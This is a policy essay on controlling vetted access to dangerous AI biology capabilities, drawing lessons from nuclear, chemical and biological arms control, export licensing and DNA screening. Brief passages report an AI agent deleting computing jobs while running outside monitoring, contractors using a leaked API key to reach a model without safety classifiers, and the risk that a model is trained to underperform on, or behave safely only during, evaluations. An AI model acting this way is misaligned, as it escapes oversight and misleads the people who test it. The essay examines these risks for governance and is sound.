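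Anthropic also confirmed a separate breach after someone outside the company tipped it off in April 2026. A few people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get hold of an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

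### Controls that do not depend on intent

The best reply to all this is that a developer does not need to know what people intend if it can limit what any one of them can do. Banks count the money without assuming that their cashiers are thieves. Four kinds of control apply the same idea to approved users.

**Narrow permissions** restrict each person to the capability that the approved project needs. A virologist who studies vaccine escape could get fuller answers about one family of viruses while classifiers still block her questions about toxins. If her motives are bad, or someone steals her login, these restrictions limit the damage. The Dutch laboratory restricted Khan's access on paper but did not enforce the restrictions. Narrow permissions help least when the legitimate work is itself dangerous, as it was for Ivins, whose job required anthrax.

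Expiry ends access on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This matters because vetting assesses a person at one point in time, and people change jobs, allegiances and plans. Expiry also helps people find mistakes they aren't looking for. If the setting that switched off the contractors' classifiers had expired after a month, someone would have had to ask why 50,000 people needed it.

**Two-person rules** require a second approved person to agree before a sensitive step. In the invented example, about one approved user in 19,000 was malicious, so the chance that two users chosen at random are both malicious is about one in 360 million. But real pairs are not random. An attacker can recruit a friend, and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. The rule still forces a lone attacker to find an accomplice or deceive the second approver. Anthropic requires approval from two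 parties for access to its model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

Logging lets the developer compare what people do with what they said they would do. One question about a virus reveals little, but a month of questions may show that a user has moved away from the approved project. For this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says it caught several attacks from compromised accounts only by examining many requests together. Some customers now pay for a service that keeps no data, and ai.rud.is expects heavily regulated ones to resist the change. Their concern is reasonable, since a stored record of drug research is worth stealing, but the chikungunya platform used a no-retention service to hide its content.

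A log is useful only if someone reads it in time. The army laboratory's entry system recorded Ivins's night-time visits, but investigators examined their significance only after people had died. In another incident, which ai.rud.is describes, one of an Anthropic employee's AI agents deleted many computing jobs while the agents were running outside the company's monitoring. The company found out from the damage, and without records it could not confirm its belief that the deletion was an honest mistake.

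These controls work better on actions than on information, because nobody can take back an answer. This is a reason to keep blocking the few answers most useful to an attacker, even for approved users.

Vetting checks rely on colleagues and employers who would object to misuse. Khan's colleague, for example, reported him because he disapproved of what he saw Khan doing. These checks fail in a laboratory that secretly works for a weapons programme, because the person who provides the second signature belongs to the same programme and the employer confirms that the project is genuine.

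## What arms-control treaties and inspections offer as models

Checks by employers and colleagues fail when a government runs the weapons programme itself. Diplomats wrote the main arms-control treaties for cases like this, when a whole state may be lying and other states want evidence. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have a treaty, but radiological weapons do not. The treaties differ greatly in what inspectors may see, which affects how much of each could apply to AI.

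### Counting nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain. Countries that renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material and keeps accounts, which the inspectors compare with their own measurements. At the end of each period they calculate:

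unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material in a facility's records should match the amount measured there, apart from measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares any loss with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If the material could quickly be made into a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

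Accounts alone are not precise enough for large plants. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can reach 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. The accounts cover only the material and sites that a state has declared, and Iraq's secret programme used undeclared sites and foreign suppliers. Allison and Herzog write that the programme's discovery in 1991 and problems in North Korea prompted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader authority in the countries that accept it.

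### What inspectors could count in AI

Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a store leaves less of it there. If someone copies a file of model weights, the original stays in place and the accounts still balance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. An inspector could count the official copies but not the rest.

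Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the largest models can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying easier to detect. A company can therefore try to stop a leak by measuring how much data leaves the computers that hold its weights. Knowledge is harder to track because a person can carry it out of the building in their head.

Knowledge also has no measure like the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is eight kilograms for plutonium. That amount is about equally useful whichever store it came from, but one answer that solves an attacker's problem may help them more than a thousand that do not. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers, but that is a guess about people, while the IAEA's figure is based on physics.

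Hosted access is much easier to count. A developer could keep accounts of the users it has exempted from its classifiers:

expected exemptions = opening number + newly granted − withdrawn

An inspector would compare the result with the number of accounts the software lets through unfiltered. A check like this could have exposed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor accounts, but only if it started from the software's settings, because the company's list of approved exemptions did not include the contractors.

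The inspector would also need to trust the logs, which the company writes. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that lets states exchange records of their warheads without revealing sensitive details. It uses cryptographic commitments, which are codes computed from the records. A commitment reveals nothing about a record's contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. A developer could likewise send an inspector a commitment to each day's access log and later reveal only the entries the inspector selects. This would expose later tampering but not events the company never logged, such as the missing classifier warnings for Anthropic's contractors.

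Someone on site could look for such omissions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes placing full-time auditors inside AI developers, and cites the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The proposed auditors would enforce an international halt to certain AI research, but an auditor with the same access could also check exemptions and logs.

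The NPT's promise of peaceful benefits may be a better model for AI than its accounting of nuclear material. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, partly to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. Ansari describes a proposal by Ho and colleagues for an international body that would provide access to AI, with this fuel bank as one precedent. A country could then use a capable biology model over a network without holding the weights. As with fuel, the offer would appeal only to governments that trusted the supplier not to cut them off.

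### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The ban therefore covers any new poison made as a weapon, even if nobody has listed it. This would include any of the 40,000 molecules that Urbina's drug-discovery model proposed in 2022, if someone made one to use as a weapon.

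Purpose is difficult to inspect, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors visit:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses.
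- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that is now an ingredient of plastics.

The lists can lag behind the weapons. Members did not add the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1 until 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, although the ban on using them as weapons already applied.

AI developers could combine a list with a rule about purpose in the same way. A list of sensitive capabilities would determine which users to vet and which requests to log, and a general ban on helping anyone make a weapon would cover anything the list missed. Several companies already do something similar. The CWC's quantity thresholds would not work for AI, because a model can design a molecule without producing any of it.

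Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have to enter chemical plants that hold trade secrets and military sites that hold state secrets. In a managed-access inspection, the host may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Its staff can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A host that refuses to show something must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is not hiding a violation. Vetted access to AI, which some groups also call "managed access", works in the opposite direction by letting approved people see more than the public does.

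An inspector at an AI company could use the same methods. The inspector might pick 50 exempt accounts at random and ask for proof that each had an approval, an expiry date and a working log, while the company covered the users' names and conversations. This would show whether the company followed its own rules, but the inspector could not tell whether a user's questions were innocent without reading them.

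Confidentiality rules continue to apply after the visit. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organisation grades information by sensitivity and shares it only with people who need to know it, and a commission of member states can hear disputes about leaks. AI companies have been reluctant to show outsiders their safeguards or users' data, and similar rules would partly address that reluctance.

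The convention's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at short notice, at any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Fear of these inspections may have deterred some violations, but governments also seem unwilling to accuse another state so publicly. They might be just as reluctant to use the same power in an AI treaty.

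The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, who tell its director-general how new science affects the convention. In 2025 it set up a temporary working group to study AI's risks and its possible uses in the organisation's work. A standing board like this would suit AI because it can recommend changes to a list without reopening a treaty. But the board only advises, and member states decide whether to act.

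### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has a similar rule about purpose. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the council's five permanent members can veto action. Members also agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and other relevant activities, but many do not submit them.

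The Soviet Union built up Biopreparat while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention and one of its three depositaries, the states that keep the convention's official texts.

Of the three treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention is the only one whose members never agreed on a way to check compliance. Inspection is difficult partly because organisms reproduce. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample and destroy it before a visit, so inspectors would learn little from comparing receipts with shipments. Model weights raise a similar problem because they can also be copied and deleted.

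States party to the Biological Weapons Convention came closest to agreeing on inspections in 2001. After more than six years of negotiation, they had a draft protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the text, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Addressing one objection would have worsened the other, because inspectors who see more catch more cheats but also learn more secrets. The talks collapsed, and nobody has revived the protocol.

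In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose subjects include compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to adopt a plan for new bodies on scientific review and international cooperation, though these are less contentious than inspection. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate. The next review conference is due by 2027.

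### Confirming a fact behind a barrier

Nuclear inspectors have also had to see enough without learning too much, and scientists have found a partial technical solution. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify plutonium from dismantled warheads. Inspectors wanted to confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium. The two countries could not let them measure it in the usual way, because the plutonium's shape, mass and composition would reveal the warhead's design. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), the partners considered every possible method and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

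They settled on an information barrier, a sealed system that measures the object and shows only whether it passes. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The two sides agree on unclassified reference values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.
2. The host places the closed container in a shielded enclosure with radiation detectors.
3. A computer inside compares the measurements with the reference values.
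4. The inspector sees only whether each result is above or below the agreed value.
5. If anyone opens the enclosure, a separate security system shuts everything down.

Suppose the agreed minimum is 500 g and the container holds 3 kg. The inspector learns that it holds more than 500 g and nothing else about the mass.

The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must be sure that it measures the object instead of always showing a pass (authentication). These needs conflict because the equipment has to be made in the host's country and stay under its control, while a full examination by the inspector might expose stored secrets. The partners planned to give the IAEA test samples that should pass and others that should fail, but Shea still called authentication the agency's most challenging task. The initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement in force,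 although scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

Another weakness of agreed thresholds is that a host who knows them also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston observe in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In the example above, the host could remove 2 kg of plutonium and still pass. Glaser and his colleagues prefer to compare each warhead with a template, a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as real.

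### The zero-knowledge version

The same three researchers developed their idea in a 2014 Nature paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this design, the equipment never records the secret, so there is no secret data to hide behind a barrier.

Glaser and colleagues explain the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each.

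If each bag holds 30 marbles and each bucket 412, Bob finds 442 in both. He knows the bags match, but he cannot work out that each held 30 because he never saw the 412 marbles in each bucket. Alice could cheat by preparing one unequal pair, but there is only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave that pair unchecked.

In the warhead version, the marbles are bubbles that neutrons create in small detectors. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and dense parts block more of them, so the pattern of bubbles would form an image of the inside. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with the opposite of the expected image. If an unblocked beam would make 1,200 bubbles in a detector, and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500, the host preloads 700. A matching warhead brings every detector to about 1,200, so the inspector sees a uniform pattern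 instead of an image.

The host could preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the odds of getting away with it. Suppose there are *n* objects, one of them the genuine reference, and the test misses a mismatch with probability β. The host's best strategy is to make all the others fakes, with detectors to match. The chance of success is then at most

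1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

The first term is the chance that the inspector happens to pair everything as the host hoped. With ten objects and a 10% miss rate, the result is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Repeating the test with fresh random choices would cut this to about 0.04.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors. They tested one pattern identical to the reference and four altered ones, and found that the system could confirm a match and pick out significant differences. They used a single viewing angle and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the physics but gives little evidence of how a real inspection would go.

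*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, found serious practical problems with the method. It shows only that objects are alike, so a row of identical empty containers would pass unless the inspector had good reason to trust the reference object. Glaser and his colleagues had suggested taking the reference from a deployed missile, reasoning that a country would not arm its missiles with fakes. The inspector would then have to keep track of that warhead between inspections. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested a different physical method, acknowledges that this method also depends on an authentic template.

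Failed tests can also leak secrets. If the neutron source did not switch on, the detectors would show only what the host had preloaded, a negative image of the warhead. A slight misalignment would reveal edges, and small errors could add up over many inspections. Proponents see the leak as a deterrent to cheating, but it would also expose the secrets of an honest host whose equipment failed. Even if everything worked, some doubt would remain. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that inspectors can often identify a fake but cannot prove that a warhead is genuine without opening it.

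### When an agency and a company both have secrets

An agency that tests an AI model has the same problem as the warhead inspector, except that both sides have secrets to protect, the agency its questions and the company its model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals for outside testing protect only the company, often by letting it see or approve the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a company that knows the questions could train its model to do badly on them or to behave safely only during the test.

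Secure enclaves can serve as a computerised information barrier. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint of software they have already examined, and send in the weights and the questions only if the two match. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

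The fingerprint solves part of the authentication problem the Trilateral Initiative faced, because anyone can rebuild public software and check that it produces the same fingerprint. They would still have to trust the hardware.

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined took part in a trial. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) calls it a successful demonstration that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control over a test. That is a fair description of the procedure, but neither side risked a real secret. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's data. Preparing and approving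 the test took about 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfer and computation, and the slow part was getting people to agree on what the software could do.

In a later trial with real assets, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The design also lets each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.

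Trask and his co-authors acknowledge that the protection still depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' independence. An agency with more sensitive questions should ask for another company's cloud or use its own building. Ansari adds that the makers of such systems generally do not claim protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which a foreign intelligence service might attempt.

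Enclaves could have helped when the NNSA tested Anthropic's nuclear classifier but could not share classified examples. If the enclave had been on a system approved for nuclear secrets, NNSA officials could have run such examples through the classifier and released only the error rates. Measuring the error rate on real conversations would still be difficult, because encryption does not help determine which of them are harmful.

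Testing AI models also raises the problem of the trusted reference warhead. An enclave can prove that a test ran on a particular file of weights, but the company might submit a weaker model than the one it sells. An evaluator could choose harmless questions at the last minute, put them to both the model in the enclave and the public service, and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution but might miss a model that differed only on dangerous subjects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes special hardware to verify that the right model is under test, but Ansari says that hardware still needs research and development.

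### Copying whole regimes for AI

Some researchers want to borrow arms control's institutions as well as its techniques. Ansari reviews proposals, including Haydn Belfield's for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the NPT. The case for them is that advanced chips, like nuclear material, have both civilian and dangerous uses, are expensive, come from a few suppliers and can be counted. Ansari also cites Baker's view that, with preparation, verification would be no harder than the problems nuclear arms control has already managed.

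Ansari accepts the comparison only in part. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find them. The IAEA depends on the consent of states and took decades to build. The tools a treaty would need most are also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Meanwhile, new methods could let developers train capable models on fewer chips, or on chips spread across many sites.

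Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including interviews with researchers, for which the CWC is a precedent, and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher acknowledges that verification would be difficult. About half of the innovations behind two leading open models took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. Clusters of that size are far harder to spot than a uranium enrichment plant, and no known method could find them all.

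These proposals mostly concern who may train a powerful model. An inspector counting chips would not learn whether an approved virologist had misused an answer, or whether someone was running published weights on a few computers in a laboratory. For vetted access, the more useful precedents are narrower, such as random checks of exempt accounts under managed-access rules and tests that protect both sides' secrets. A government could require these measures of the companies it regulates without waiting for a treaty.

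## What export controls and licences offer as models

Treaties set out what states may do, while governments use export controls and licences to decide whether a particular company may ship a particular machine to a particular buyer. These controls resemble vetted access more closely than treaty inspections do, because an official considers one applicant, one item and one stated use, then approves the request, refuses it or attaches conditions.

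### Supplier groups and a duty on every state

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member governments maintain two lists. The first covers goods made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Members normally supply these to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The second covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools.

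The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran with the help of materials bought abroad. Its 42 member countries and the European Union agree on lists of precursors, pathogens, toxins and production equipment.

Neither group can bind its members. They decide by consensus, and each government then grants or refuses licences under its own law. Members can also waive the rules for political reasons, as in 2008, when the nuclear suppliers exempted India from the condition on safeguards although India had never joined the NPT.

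Two of the Australia Group's practices would suit AI. Its members apply "catch-all" controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for a weapon. Members also tell one another when they refuse a licence, and a member considering essentially the same sale is supposed to consult the one that refused it. This stops a buyer from trying the next country.

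The public descriptions of AI companies' vetting programmes mention no such consultation. The operator of the chikungunya platform that Anthropic banned sent its biology requests to other companies' models instead. Sharing refusals would make this harder, but it would also spread mistakes, since most of the people a company refuses are probably honest. Companies should treat another company's refusal as a reason to ask questions, not as grounds for an automatic ban. They would also need to know that competition law allows them to share refusals. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government publish guidance on this for cloud companies that share information about risky customers.

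Supplier groups have limited membership, and treaties mainly bind states. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold centrifuge technology through private companies and middlemen, some of them in countries with weak export laws. In April 2004, soon after the network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. States may not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw such efforts. They must also secure sensitive materials and control exports, including the funds and services that support a sale.

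The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority. It covers technology as well as materials, but only technology that a treaty, a supplier group or a national list already controls. It does not mention AI or cover radiological weapons. A government could reasonably read it as a duty to stop companies from giving terrorists controlled technology through a chatbot, but each state chooses its own "appropriate" measures. The committee that oversees the resolution depends on governments' own reports and cannot inspect or punish anyone.

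### Technology that crosses no border

Customs officers can inspect goods, but much of what a weapons programme needs can be shared by email, by telephone or in training courses. Officials call these intangible transfers, and the Australia Group extended its guidelines to them in 2002. Because nobody can search every email, governments rely on exporters to recognise controlled information, apply for a licence and keep records that an auditor can check.

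A Department of Energy regulation, Part 810, requires US companies and citizens to get authorisation to help with nuclear activities abroad, even if they only give advice or training. The department has approved most ordinary reactor work in advance for a list of friendly countries. Work elsewhere needs specific approval, as does help with enrichment or with separating plutonium from used fuel in any foreign country. The Secretary of Energy must find that the help would not harm US interests, and the State Department must agree. Three other agencies also give their views.

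The Commerce Department controls exports of most dual-use technology. Its rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so a conversation in an American laboratory can require an export licence. The rules don't count citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as asylum, as foreign nationals.

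The rules leave out two large bodies of information. The first is "published" technology, which anyone can get and is free to pass on, for example from a library, a public website or a subscription open to all. The second is the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. This second exclusion does not cover controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work.

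### A postdoctoral researcher asks a vetted model

Suppose a foreign postdoctoral researcher at an American university is developing a vaccine against a virus on the control list. Her laboratory has an approved account with an AI company, and the model gives her a detailed solution to a problem in producing the virus. The solution is unpublished and counts as controlled technology. Someone of her nationality needs a licence to receive it, and nobody has applied for one.

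If there was an export, it was the technology in the answer, since the model's weights never left the company's computers. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. General advice about virology would not have counted as controlled technology, because the controls apply to information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item.

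The published-information rule would protect the answer if the model had repeated a step from an open journal. In this case the model worked the step out by combining published facts, and lawyers have not settled whether such a result counts as published. A company with a public chatbot could argue that it does, since anyone may subscribe and ask the same question. Vetted access weakens that argument, because the company has deliberately kept the answer from most people. Withholding details of the H5N1 experiments similarly risked bringing them under export controls.

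The exclusion for fundamental research may not help her. If she had found the solution herself and planned to publish it, it would be a result of her research. If the company supplied it, it looks more like controlled technology provided for her research. A scientist who uses a model to analyse her own data falls between these cases, and there is no clear rule for deciding which one applies.

Who made the export is also unsettled. The company is the obvious candidate because its computers sent the answer, but it could reply that it only provided a tool. The Commerce Department accepted a similar argument in 2009, when it advised that a company renting out computing power is generally not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. But a cloud customer brings the technical content, whereas here the model supplied it. The university might share responsibility because it gave her the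 account.

The law is much clearer if an American colleague asks the question and shows her the answer. The colleague has then released controlled technology to a foreign national, and the university may be liable as the employer. The uncertainty about cases where she asks it herself matters because the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

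Restricting a programme to American organisations, as OpenAI first did with GPT-Rosalind, does not solve the problem, because deemed exports happen inside the country. Applying for a licence for each answer would not work either, because US agencies can take up to 90 days to decide. A licence for the postdoc's whole project would be more practical. It could name the virus, the kind of help and the people involved, and the company could set the model's permissions to match.

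A developer may reduce its legal exposure by removing all restrictions on access to a model. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, the published-information rule normally puts them outside the Commerce Department's controls. Yet the same developer might need a licence to let one vetted foreign scientist ask a restricted model a question. The rule makes sense as a way to protect open science, but it gives developers no reason to choose restricted access, which is safer.

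### Approving people and places

The US select agent programme licenses laboratories to hold several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory's registration specifies the organisms, the rooms, the work and the people with access. It also names a responsible official, who must inspect the laboratory every year and answer for its compliance. A laboratory cannot send a listed organism to another without approval.

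Strong radioactive sources come under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation known as Part 37. It leaves more of the decision to employers:

| | Select agents | Strong radioactive sources (Part 37) |
|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | The FBI searches its records for legal bars to access, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or suspected links to terrorism | The employer confirms identity, work history and education, asks about the person's reputation, and obtains an FBI criminal-record check |
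| How often | At least every three years | A new criminal-record check every ten years |
| Who decides | The CDC or the Department of Agriculture, using the FBI's findings | A reviewing official whom the employer appoints |

The FBI checks each person for disqualifying facts, while the laboratory and the officials who approve its registration judge whether the person needs the pathogen. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability before giving access and keep watching for problems afterwards. Part 37 requires more information about a person's life, but an employee could go nearly ten years before the next required criminal-record check. Someone who has not passed the Part 37 check may still enter if an approved colleague escorts them.

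AI companies could combine the better parts of the two schemes. An employer, such as a university, knows whether a scientist needs a capability, and a government can search records that neither the employer nor the AI company can see. The company could let the employer judge need and ask a government agency for a yes or no on whether the scientist is legally barred, so it would never handle anyone's criminal record. Congress would probably have to authorise these checks, because it created the FBI's role for holders of dangerous organisms, not for users of software.

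Part 37 also requires sellers of the strongest sources to check a buyer's licence with the authority that issued it or in an official database. This check was missing for the weaker sources that undercover investigators bought with forged papers. An AI company could similarly confirm a scientist's approval with the university when opening the account, and again when the approval is due to expire.

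### Buying synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely send a DNA sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the safeguards back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. It describes how the government and private companies then developed screening through a series of reactive steps. Suppliers learned to check both the sequence and the customer. The federal guidance that followed, including the US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (HHS, 2023), was voluntary.

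On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will come fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. An order will go through these steps:

1. The supplier verifies the customer.
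2. Screening software checks every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, against sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. The operator of the software reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.
4. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

Suppliers previously vouched largely for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now write the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

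The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a better precedent for AI than the rules for DNA ordered by post, because it restricts what the machine can do after the sale. A developer could similarly require a downloaded biological tool to contact a server before a sensitive task, although a skilled user with the weights might remove the check.

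NTI's main criticism is that the policy covers only buyers with federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do no screening. The penalties also depend on federal money, so they would not deter a privately funded terrorist. A researcher who violates the policy can lose up to five years of funding, the violation can count against the whole institution, and a false claim of compliance may be fraud against the government.

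*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, describes similarly mixed reactions from other biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but warned that the minimum length and the use of several suppliers still allow evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not require owners of older benchtop machines to replace them, that it applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering DNA made from scratch.

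The policy may still lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to American customers, as Hopkins (2026) argued in August in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. That seems plausible for large suppliers, which would find it simpler to screen every order than to separate federally funded customers from the rest, but less so for small suppliers with no such customers. Hopkins also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. NIST will have to guard against this because it needs the companies' expertise to write workable tests.

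Most sequence screening systems look for similarity to known threats, but The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look different while keeping a dangerous function. Under an earlier federal standard, screening by function was due to start on 13 October. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard. The new policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, subject to available funding.

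Congress could extend screening to every buyer. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking it to do so in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in this because a check at the DNA supplier makes a failure of their safeguards less dangerous. That interest does not make the argument wrong, and the manufacturers who signed would have to pay for the screening.

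Under the November policy, a DNA supplier must also screen a dangerous sequence even when it knows the customer well. AI companies often don't apply an equivalent check to approved users. OpenAI, for example, removed real-time blocking for approved users of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Instead of blocking every flagged request from an approved user, a company could ask the user to confirm that the request belongs to the approved project, much as a supplier telephones a known customer about a surprising order.

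### Reviewing research before it starts

A separate US policy regulates dangerous experiments, whatever materials they use. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and changing which species it infects. The policy replaces rules that relied mainly on lists of organisms and types of experiment, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains.

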